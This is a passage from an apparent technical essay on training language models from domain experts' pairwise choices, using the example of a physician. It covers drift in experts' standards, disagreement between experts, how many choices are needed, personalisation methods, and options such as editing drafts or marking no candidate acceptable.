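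The method of judging also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers to new questions. When people compared the selected answers with another model's, the choice-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A physician who trains a model by choosing may therefore see a larger improvement when testing it by choosing than when scoring its replies individually.

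### When the standard itself changes

Individual picks can vary around a fixed standard, but the standard can also change. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, using the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category while that person is labelling examples of it. Someone sorting web pages into "cat" and "not cat" may not consider whether lions count until the first lion appears. Their earlier labels may then follow a different rule from their later ones.

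In one test reported in Amershi (2016), *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They gave the same label 81.7% of the time on average. For six of the nine, significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other. This suggests that their standards had shifted, because if the standard stays fixed and errors are independent, about as many labels should change from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". The shift occurred even though these experts presumably knew what inconsistent labels do to a model.

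Something similar happens when people judge the output of language models. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who had built software with such models and had the technical skill our physician lacks. Their task was to develop automatic checks for a model that listed the well-known people, places and organisations mentioned in tweets. They marked outputs good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen looked for checks that matched their marks.

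Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output in which some item was not a proper noun, and later wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another started to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call these changes criteria drift. They describe the problem as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

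The researchers doubt that an hour or two of grading would settle the participants' criteria, because the participants were adjusting them to the particular outputs in front of them. A new model makes new kinds of mistakes, which could prompt new criteria. The researchers compare this to the way teachers revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a small study of one expert reader, also found changes that were not random. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, for example "disruption" or "negotiation", then repeated the task twice for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Consistency, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels.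 In two of the myths, the same labels often reappeared one step earlier or later. Shvets was the only reader, had also invented the labels, and looked for this shift only after noticing it. Still, an expert can apparently divide a text in much the same way each time but classify the parts differently. Similarly, a physician might notice the same abrupt sentence in a reply on two occasions but consider it rude the first time and efficient the second.

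### Noise or learning?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that machine-learning researchers commonly treat all such variation as noise, even though ambiguous items and differing interpretations contribute to it as well as simple mistakes. The cause of a contradiction matters when training a model, because two contradictory picks deserve equal weight if they differ because of noise, but the later pick should replace the earlier one if the physician has learned something.

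On a pessimistic reading, drift in an expert's standards undermines the early choices. Suppose a physician makes 300 picks and realises only after the first hundred that replies should ask about other symptoms. A third of the training pairs then reflect a standard the physician has abandoned. Ordinary preference fine-tuning treats early and late picks alike, so the model learns a mixture of the old and new standards.

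A more hopeful interpretation of drift is that seeing candidates helps people find out what they want. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* said that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. The two who graded outputs first were glad they had, and one of them found rules that were missing from the prompt. Similarly, in the interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

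The hopeful reading weakens the case for writing a rubric in advance, since the rubric's author would be committing to criteria before discovering what they should be. But it supports looking at outputs more than choosing between them, since a physician who edits drafts or revises a prompt also sees what the model does wrong. And those two people changed their minds because they were asked for reasons, not because they were asked to choose again.

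A change in standards isn't always an improvement. The participants who went from requiring all proper nouns to requiring most of them may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have grown used to a model that couldn't follow it. A physician who reads 200 hurried replies could similarly come to accept them. *Guidance or Misdirection?* warns that practice questions in health surveys can anchor people on the first options they see, so a preference that is stable after practice may just reflect an early example.

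Consistency is not always a good sign either. On two occasions, one practitioner using EvalGen marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. Marking this way would raise repeat agreement but make the marks a worse guide to what the person wanted.

Keswani and colleagues found that many of their steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. The choices alone may not show why. These people might have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a model should follow the later choices, or they might have become tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier choices are better.

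Abercrombie and colleagues took texts that people had disagreed on or labelled inconsistently, and asked two researchers trained in language processing to mark each one as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The two researchers often disagreed, and their final categories did not explain which texts people labelled inconsistently.

Some practical measures help even without a full diagnosis. Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that let people sort the examples in each category into groups, such as lions or cat posters, and move a whole group to another category if they changed their minds. People using it revised more labels and were more consistent than with ordinary labelling. A physician could similarly tag pairs that raise the same question, such as whether to recommend a medicine before asking about other symptoms, and later change all those picks at once.

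Whoever runs the training could also show the physician some of the first pairs again at the end, in a new order, and ask for a reason for any pick that changes. If most of the changes go the same way and the physician can explain them, the physician needs to redo the early picks on that question. If the changes go both ways and the physician can't explain them, the pairs are probably close calls, and keeping both picks trains the model to rate the two outputs about equally.

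## Whether domain experts agree with one another and choose better than lay people

Physicians who each choose consistently may still prefer different replies, so a practice with five physicians has to decide whose choices to train its model on. A model trained on one physician's choices learns that person's habits along with their medical judgement. Training on all five physicians' choices combines their standards and may produce a model that suits none of them.

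The Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of the effect. If a share q of the physicians pick reply A over reply B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is:

rA − rB = log( q / (1 − q) )

Preference fine-tuning exaggerates majorities. If 70% pick A over B, the reward gap between the two replies is 0.85. Training with DPO to the best fit multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), which is about 4,800 when β is 0.1. A model that was equally likely to write either reply at the start would then write A almost every time, rather than 70% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but it pushes in the same direction.

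Different people can also make up the majority on different points. Suppose three physicians each want a reply to include two of three things: a question about symptoms, a list of warning signs and a date for a follow-up. Each would leave out a different one. Two of the three physicians want each item, so the model learns to include all three and writes longer replies than any of the physicians wanted.

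### How often experts agree

The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which would take an expert about seven hours each. Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, and explained their ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

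The team removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, so some graders may have guessed which model wrote the text. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Pairs of graders averaged 71% agreement when comparing a model's work with a human professional's, counting half a point when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement is also higher when one side usually wins. If graders preferred the human's work 80% of the time, two of them would match on 68% of comparisons (0.8 squared plus 0.2 squared) even if their choices didn't depend on the particular work being compared. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Our physician would usually compare two decent replies from one current model, so agreement with colleagues could well be lower.

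Lawyers agreed a little less often. In Yang and colleagues' *JudgmentBench*, 66.2% of practising lawyers' picks matched the majority pick of the other lawyers who had judged the same task and the same two levels of quality. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the answers, so they might have agreed more on identical ones. Removing any one of the 51 lawyers left the share of picks that favoured the better answer between 66.1% and 67.5%, so no single lawyer had much effect on that result.

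Some smaller studies found less agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts ranked machine-written research reports by their own preference, three at a time, and agreement was 55.0%. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians compared answers from audio-processing models on 30 medical cases. The two attending physicians, the most senior in the group, agreed 52.9% of the time, and the residents agreed with one another 59.8% of the time. Physicians could call a tie, so random picks would have matched less than half the time. The six physicians had only 18 comparisons in common, and one more match between the attendings would have raised their agreement by almost six percentage points.

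Physicians differ much more on some questions than on others. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians said what they would do in 50 cases where the choice depended on values. Any two physicians chose the same action in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the pair. A practice that trained a model on one physician's choices could therefore get a very different model by training on another's.

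### Agreement on selected cases

The experts in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) were ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Unlike our physician, they had machine-learning skill, but they too were judging work in their own field. An AI model had written 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues inferred choices from the scores, so a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2 counted as choosing the first.

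Before the discussions, two researchers made the same choice 53% of the time, hardly more often than by chance. Agreement did not improve after discussion, at 49%. It was clearly higher, at 68%, only for choices that researchers made after discussion and with "strong" confidence, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues narrowed the selection further for the finished test. They kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do on them, the team took each proposal's score from a second researcher who had not discussed it with the first, and counted the higher-scored proposal as the pick. These picks matched the first researcher's 77% of the time. The two scores in a pair often came from different people, which probably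 lowers the figure. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% agreement therefore applies to cases selected for being clear. A physician choosing between everyday replies would face many of the unclear pairs that this kind of filter removes.

### Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

Two people can see the same differences between outputs and still give different scores because one of them is stricter. *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) shows how much this can matter among eye specialists. Retinopathy of prematurity is a retinal disease of premature babies, and abnormal blood vessels called "plus disease" are an important sign that a baby needs treatment. Six specialists with at least ten years' experience of the condition classified images as normal, "pre-plus"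 or plus, and also judged which image in a pair looked more severe.

Their classifications agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.27. The rankings from their comparisons were much closer, with an average correlation of 0.84. The two numbers are not on the same scale, however. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

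Kappa falls when specialists use different cut-points for a diagnosis, but the correlation between their rankings does not. Ophthalmology Times reports that eight experts, given the same 100 images, diagnosed plus disease in as few as 6 or as many as 29. If two experts ranked the images identically, but one diagnosed the worst 6 and the other the worst 29, they would give the same diagnosis for 77 images. Chance would produce 68.5% agreement, so kappa would be 0.085/0.315, or 0.27, which is as low as the real specialists' average. *SmartPlus* likewise attributes most of the variation among specialists to different cut-points.

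Asking physicians to choose between two replies removes differences in strictness in the same way. But the cut-point also matters, because somebody has to decide which babies to treat and which replies are safe to send, and neither can be decided from a ranking alone.

Teachers and education researchers use the same technique for essays and call it comparative judgement. Teachers say which of two essays is better, and software turns many such choices into a ranking. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 data sets from education and other fields and found that ten comparisons per script are generally enough, which is more lenient than earlier guidelines. Each comparison covers two scripts, so 100 essays need about 500 comparisons. They also recommend raising the usual threshold for reliability from 0.7 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means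 that the scores contain no noise.

Pooled choices can produce a reliable ranking even when individual choices are unreliable. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often picked the weaker answer, but their pooled choices still ranked the levels of quality well. Pooling works because many choices involve the same few items. But if a physician compares two replies to each of 500 patient messages, each reply appears in only one comparison, so mistakes can only average out across different messages during training.

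Scoring can also be consistent when people have something to score against. Bouwer, in *Comparative Approaches to the Assessment of Writing*, found that rating essays against benchmark texts was highly consistent and measured the same quality as comparing essays did, though the ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale. Rating against a benchmark is itself partly a comparison. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10 after only brief instructions, and their scores correlated at 0.70. Exam answers have fairly settled standards, unlike replies to worried patients.

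### Disagreement and error

When two physicians choose differently, one of them may have slipped, or they may want different things. Repeat agreement helps to tell these apart. Suppose two experts each repeat their own choices with probability R, their slips are independent, and all pairs are equally clear. Let s be the share of pairs on which the two have the same favourite. On those pairs their picks match with probability R. On the rest, they match only if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 1 − R. So:

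Agreement = sR + (1 − s)(1 − R)

s = (agreement + R − 1) / (2R − 1)

| Agreement between two experts | Same favourite if each repeats 75% of choices | Same favourite if each repeats 90% of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 56% |
| 66% | 82% | 70% |
| 75% | 100% | 81% |

Agreement between experts is hard to interpret without measuring how often each expert repeats their own choices. If experts repeat only 75% of their choices, then 75% agreement between them is consistent with identical preferences. If they repeat 90%, the same agreement means that they prefer different outputs on about a fifth of the pairs.

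Asking people why they disagree is more direct. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
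| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well a proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading and missing knowledge together account for 26%, and a colleague can often correct these errors on the spot. The top two causes of disagreement account for 44%, and careful reading does not remove them. Evidence might eventually show whether a technique generalises, but no experiment can settle how much novelty should count.

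Psychiatrists are the clearest case of experts who disagree without making mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, using a detailed rubric, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the replies. They disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder.

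Most of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. The stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues describe three outlooks, which put safety, continued engagement or cultural context first, and argue that an average of the three scores represents none of these outlooks.

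Part of this disagreement might disappear if the psychiatrists chose between replies instead of scoring them, since general strictness doesn't affect a choice. But if neither reply told the user that it came from an AI, choosing would also hide the strict psychiatrist's main objection, that both should. Other differences would remain. Given a safe but cold reply and a warmer but slightly riskier one, a psychiatrist who puts safety first would probably choose differently from one who worries that the user will close the chat.

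Clinicians can agree more closely when the question is narrower. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies that offered emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed what the user said. The physicians who applied HealthBench's shared criteria also faced a narrow question, but still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases.

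### Experts and lay choosers

Experts' choices may still be useful even if experts agree with one another only moderately, because an early comparison suggests that they look for different things than lay people do. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired people with a degree and work experience in one of seven fields, such as biology, economics or history. These experts chose between two answers to a question from Reddit and explained each choice. Some answers came from people and others from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

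Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers more often cited conciseness or specific detail, which anyone can judge. The most common deciding reason in both groups was ease of understanding.

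The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups judged different questions. The experts also had to explain their choices, while the crowdworkers could skip this step. The experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them room for more reasons.

Experts are still influenced by presentation. *Preferred, Not Safer* analysed 5,146 choices by clinicians, using the clinicians' own ratings of the answers and the answers' length to explain them. Of the part these factors could explain, accuracy and harmlessness accounted for 48.3%, and length, clarity and completeness for 51.7%. In urology the second share was 66.4%. The data are too limited to support the paper's conclusion that expert knowledge does not protect clinicians from being swayed by fluent writing. All the choices came from clinicians, so the analysis can't show whether lay people would be swayed more. It also counts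 completeness as a surface feature, whereas Xu and colleagues treat it as something only an expert can judge well. A physician who rejects a reply about itchy eyes because it leaves out the warning signs is using medical knowledge.

Whether people with different levels of expertise agreed depended on the material they judged. In the eye study, five image graders also compared images in pairs. Three were physicians without special expertise in the disease, and two were not physicians. On the larger set of 100 images, severity rankings by the experts and these graders correlated at 0.97 on average. The graders lacked the specialists' expertise, but they were not lay people picked from an online panel. At Bridgewater, by contrast, vendors' workers without investing expertise mislabelled many of its financial documents.

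A likely explanation is that damaged blood vessels are visible in the image, while a document's value to an investor depends on knowledge that is not on the page. If so, the practice could leave choices about kindness and clarity to lay people and ask its physicians only about the medicine. But someone would first have to separate the two kinds of choice, and a single choice may involve both, as when the kinder reply gives the wrong dose.

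### What to do when experts disagree

The easiest precaution is to record who made each choice, which takes one extra column in the training file. The practice can then see whether two physicians differ on everything or only on a particular question, such as how soon to suggest an appointment. It can also give more weight to reliable choosers. But measuring reliability by agreement with the others, as Zhong and colleagues partly did with their students, would be unfair to some experts. The strict psychiatrist would have looked unreliable despite applying one standard very consistently.

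Another option is to train a separate model for each expert. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve experts' disagreement instead of averaging it away. Separate models make sense for drafts that physicians edit and send under their own names, because patients already get different replies from different physicians. They make less sense for a chatbot that answers people in crisis, because the advice would depend on which psychiatrist's model a person happened to reach. If three physicians made 300 choices each, each model would also learn from 300 choices instead of 900. Physicians with similar standards could share a model if someone has recorded who made each choice.

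Experts can also try to agree on criteria before anyone chooses among outputs. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists on criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not clinicians then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. This shows that the criteria were clear enough for them to use, but another group of clinicians might have written different ones.

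Agreeing on a standard takes time and sometimes fails. The safety researchers spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for five questions and another 60 discussing them, and afterwards they agreed well only on the choices they were most confident about. The psychiatrists still disagreed widely after a session to align their standards. A practice could drop the pairs on which its physicians still disagree, but the model would then get no guidance on the most contested cases, which for the psychiatrists included suicide. Someone with authority has to pick a standard for those cases. They can often state it in a sentence, such as "remind the user that you are an AI", and add that to the model's instructions.

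## How many choices are needed, and what the options leave out

Once a practice has decided which physician's standard its model should follow, it needs to know how many choices that physician has to make. Suppose the physician wants one of 16 equally likely behaviours. A perfect choice between two candidate outputs can rule out half of the remaining behaviours, leaving eight, then four, two and one, so four choices are enough.

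Real choices contain mistakes. If a choice is right with probability p, the most information it can convey is:

Bits per choice = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A choice between two outputs conveys one bit if the person is always right, and nothing if they choose at random. The repeated choices discussed earlier suggest that people are right about 85% of the time when their preference is strong and 71% when it is slight, so each choice conveys at most 0.39 or 0.13 bits. Finding one of 16 behaviours takes four bits. That requires at least four choices if every choice is right, about 10 at 85% accuracy, and about 31 at 71%.

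Simple procedures need more choices than the minimum. If the physician answers each of the four questions five times and the majority answer is used, the 20 choices give a 90% chance of finding the right behaviour when each answer has an 85% chance of being correct. If each answer has a 71% chance of being correct, the chance of finding the right behaviour is only 52%.

Sixteen behaviours is also far too few for something as open-ended as replying to patients. The hospital study identified eight themes of a good reply. A physician might want each theme always, sometimes or never, which gives 3⁸ or 6,561 combinations. If the physician's wishes also depend on the kind of message, the number grows much faster:

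| What the physician has to specify | Bits | Minimum choices at 85% | Minimum choices at 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 behaviours | 4 | about 10 | about 31 |
| Eight themes, each always, sometimes or never | 12.7 | about 33 | about 100 |
| Eight themes, each yes or no for ten kinds of message | 80 | about 200 | about 600 |

None of these rows covers the wording of the reply. The figures also depend on every pair of replies splitting the remaining possibilities evenly, which ordinary pairs rarely do.

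However, the figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that all combinations are equally likely. Suppose earlier choices show that 90% of physicians are split equally between two of the 16 behaviours, and that the rest are spread evenly over the other 14. The uncertainty about which behaviour a new physician wants is then 1.75 bits instead of four, and the average minimum number of choices at 85% accuracy falls from about ten to between four and five.

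### Starting from what other people chose

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to a few shared considerations. Their method has five steps:

1. Many users choose between the same pairs of responses. The software puts the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair.
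2. It finds a few patterns that explain most of the table, and trains a small model to give any response a score for each pattern. These scoring functions are the same for everyone. Training adjusts the functions and each user's weights together, so that the recorded choices become more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. When a new user arrives, the functions stay fixed and the software estimates only that user's weights.
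4. It shows the new user the pair whose outcome it is least sure about, updates the weights after the choice, and repeats.
5. It produces or selects responses that score highly under those weights. The language model itself needs no further training.

Suppose one function scores warmth and another scores detail. Reply A gets 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for detail, and reply B gets 0.3 and 0.9. A physician with weights of 2 and −1 would value A at 1.4 and B at −0.3. The gap is 1.7, so the formula predicts that this physician picks A 85% of the time. A colleague with weights of 1 and 2 would value A at 1.2 and B at 2.1, and would pick B 71% of the time. The software has to learn only two numbers about each person, so a few choices can be enough. Shenfeld and colleagues used six functions in one set of experiments and eight in another.

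Most of the results come from simulated users. In one experiment, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two style preferences, such as wanting answers to be concise and humorous. The personalised responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after five choices and 85% after 20. A reward model trained only on one simulated user's choices needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance. The system learned as much from 15 carefully selected pairs as from 40 or more random ones.

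Another simulation compared choices with written instructions. It used the profiles of real people from PRISM, the earlier data set behind PRISM-X, who had each written instructions for a chatbot. Responses based on five choices beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for responses that followed the written instructions. However, a language model made the choices and judged the results, using the profiles. The people had also written general instructions, without seeing what the model did with them.

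The test with real people had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. They judged answers to general questions, so they weren't acting as experts in their own fields. Each made 15 choices to teach the system and another 15 to test it, and could answer "neither". The personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

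Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their scoring functions, which came from the simulated users, covered too few attributes to suit everyone. The study didn't test answers selected with somebody else's weights, so some of the improvement may come from features that most people like, such as an engaging tone, rather than from personalisation.

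### Picking one answer from a pool

Finding one good answer takes fewer choices than learning a general preference. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method that looks for the candidate a particular person likes best among 20 texts or 40 images generated in response to one question. It needs no choices from earlier users. UserAlign describes each candidate by a list of numbers, with similar candidates getting similar lists, and treats a person's taste as a set of weights on those numbers. In each comparison, the person chooses between the current favourite and the candidate that could still beat it by the most. Their choice rules out every set of weights that contradicts it, so it also gives information about candidates they haven't seen.

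After tests with simulated users, the team recruited 960 lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half chose as a character described to them would, and the other half followed their own preferences. In the second group, the selected text about food beat the model's default answer 79% of the time after five choices and 86% after ten. A random candidate from the pool won 44% of the time, so the choices helped. For images, the selected candidate won 80% of the time after ten choices and 82% after 20. Showing random pairs did almost as well, at 78% and 79%.

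UserAlign assumes every choice is correct, which seems risky because people often contradict themselves. If no set of weights is consistent with all the choices, it uses the one that fits them best. It also starts again with each question, and at the speeds assumed earlier, ten choices would take our physician as long as writing the reply. The method would make more sense for text the practice uses many times, such as a leaflet on eye care after surgery.

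### Passing on what earlier users taught

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes CODuel, a system that improves as more people use it. In the paper, an online tutor can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions and picks between two answers to each. CODuel learns which combinations of preferences are common and uses them as its starting point for the next student.

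A language model simulated all the students from written profiles. Two of the researchers checked 204 of the comparisons. The model's answers matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, slightly more often than the two researchers' answers matched each other.

The team measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the best ones available for each student. CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable shortfall that came from showing random pairs, but only 27% to 30% when it learned about each student from scratch. Earlier choices helped more as the number of students grew, but they helped less with new kinds of student. CODuel removed 54% of the shortfall when the student profiles were familiar and the topics were new.

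Earlier users' choices can also mislead the system. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, relying on those choices made the shortfall 13% larger than when the system learned about each user separately. CODuel therefore uses earlier choices only while they improve its predictions on average. It also reserves some probability for people unlike any earlier user, and this reserve is still at least 5% after 350 students.

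| What the method has to learn | Choices per person | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 20 texts for one question | 5 to 10 | Online workers |
| Weights on a few known style features | 15 | Science graduates and researchers |
| Which of six teaching styles suits each question | 24 | Simulated students |
| One person's style, without help from earlier users | over 500 | Simulated users |

A physician who mainly wants to adjust familiar features, such as length and warmth, might therefore need 15 to 30 choices if somebody has already collected many choices from other people. Conveying a standard without other people's choices probably takes hundreds, and in the DITTO experiment even 500 choices did not match four demonstrations. These estimates are rough because no practising domain expert took part in any of the studies in the table.

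### The specialist with an unusual standard

Methods that need few choices get most of their information from other people, which puts experts with unusual preferences at a disadvantage. In the example with 16 behaviours, suppose a physician wants one of the 14 rare ones. Each of the two popular behaviours is initially rated 63 times as likely as the one the physician wants. At 85% accuracy, each correct pick between the rare behaviour and a popular one improves the rare behaviour's odds against that popular one by a factor of 5.7, so the physician needs three more correct picks than wrong ones before the rare behaviour overtakes it.

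That physician can catch up by making more choices, but with reward factorisation, more choices may not help. Suppose a kidney specialist wants replies to include a question about kidney function before recommending a painkiller such as ibuprofen. If the shared functions score only warmth and detail, two replies that differ only in that question may get identical scores. The formula then gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever the weights, even if the specialist picks the same one every time.

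The software may also infer the wrong preference from the specialist's choices. Replies that ask about kidney function are probably a little longer, so the choices could look like a preference for detailed replies. The system would then produce longer replies, some of which still recommend ibuprofen without asking about kidney function.

Holding back some of the specialist's choices from the fitting would help detect this. If the specialist reliably makes the same choices when asked again but the fitted weights barely predict them, the functions are probably missing something the specialist cares about. CODuel's check on earlier choices would not reveal the problem, because it averages over users, and earlier choices can help most physicians while misleading one.

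One remedy is to learn the functions from other kidney specialists, but reward factorisation requires many people to judge the same pairs. Few data sets have this overlap, which is largely why Shenfeld and colleagues relied on simulated users. Even a large group of specialists could not teach the standard if none of the replies they compared included a question about kidney function.

### Candidates that are too alike

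A model's outputs often don't differ in the ways that people care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One person would like a reply that draws on their faith, and another would prefer a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, people who want it can't show that by choosing among the model's replies.

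The team surveyed 15,000 laypeople in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. For most prompts, two of the responses represented opposite ends of a value dimension and a third balanced them. One dimension ran from traditional to secular values, and another from an emphasis on security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. Almost all the English responses from 21 leading models were secular and focused on autonomy, but only 41% of people's preferences fell in that range.

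Standard practice is to sample candidates independently from a model, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, a set of four candidates sampled this way included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. More randomness did not reliably increase the variety of values.

Drawing more candidates independently would be inefficient. If four independent draws include a traditional response 15% of the time, each draw has about a 4% chance of producing one, and it would take about 23 draws to reach 60%. Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses by asking the model to write them all together and make them "represent diverse values". These sets also included a survival-oriented response 53% of the time, although the request mentioned neither traditional nor survival values.

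The team tried four methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, on the PRISM prompts. Fine-tuned models beat the original models on the desired values roughly 70% to 90% of the time when the candidates were deliberately varied, but only about as often as chance when they were ordinary. Varied candidates from a single model also worked much better than ordinary candidates from 21 models. GPT-4o made all the choices and judged the results, so the experiments show what models could learn from the candidates, but not how well they would learn from people's own choices.

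The team then used varied candidates to build a public data set, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

Asking for replies with "diverse values" probably wouldn't produce the differences that matter to a physician. Someone would have to request specific differences, such as how soon the replies suggest an appointment or which questions they include before recommending a medicine. That person would need to know which differences matter, and might not think to include questions about kidney function. Variety also makes it harder to tell which difference led the physician to choose a reply.

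### Saying that no candidate is good enough

Even varied candidates may all be unacceptable, as the 88% candidate ceiling in the APEL study showed for database queries. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person's preferences, two annotators marked every acceptable written reply in 400 situations. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations (11.5%), and both found none in 20 (5%). If the annotators had been forced to pick, the training data would have recorded unacceptable replies as chosen.

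Offering a "none of these" option doesn't ensure that the answers are used. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators compared responses from 17 models. Judging science questions required a relevant degree, and judging code required work experience as a software engineer, so these annotators were closer to domain experts than most people in such projects. Annotators could mark "Neither response is valid", but the team removed every comparison that received even one such mark. This keeps bad responses out of the training data, but it also discards the cases where the models most needed correction.

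A "none of these" answer also lets experts show that every reply is unacceptable, which ordinary choices can't. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so a choice between two good replies can look the same as a choice between two bad ones. One solution is to treat "none of these" as a further candidate with a fixed score of zero, which marks the lowest acceptable quality. Suppose reply A scores −1 and reply B scores −2. In a forced choice, the physician picks A 73% of the time, which looks like a fairly clear preference. With the extra option, the physician picks "none of these" 67% of the time, A 24% and B 9%.

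In simulations of people teaching robots, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) found that an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers (*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*). The option doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable, however, because an expert could also choose it for two equally dangerous replies.

### Letting the expert edit

A physician who rejects every candidate answer still has to reply to the patient, and the easiest way may be to repair the best candidate. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied this with nine ophthalmologists, who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited a model's draft directly for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. Direct editing was precise but took more effort than giving instructions, which introduced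 errors.

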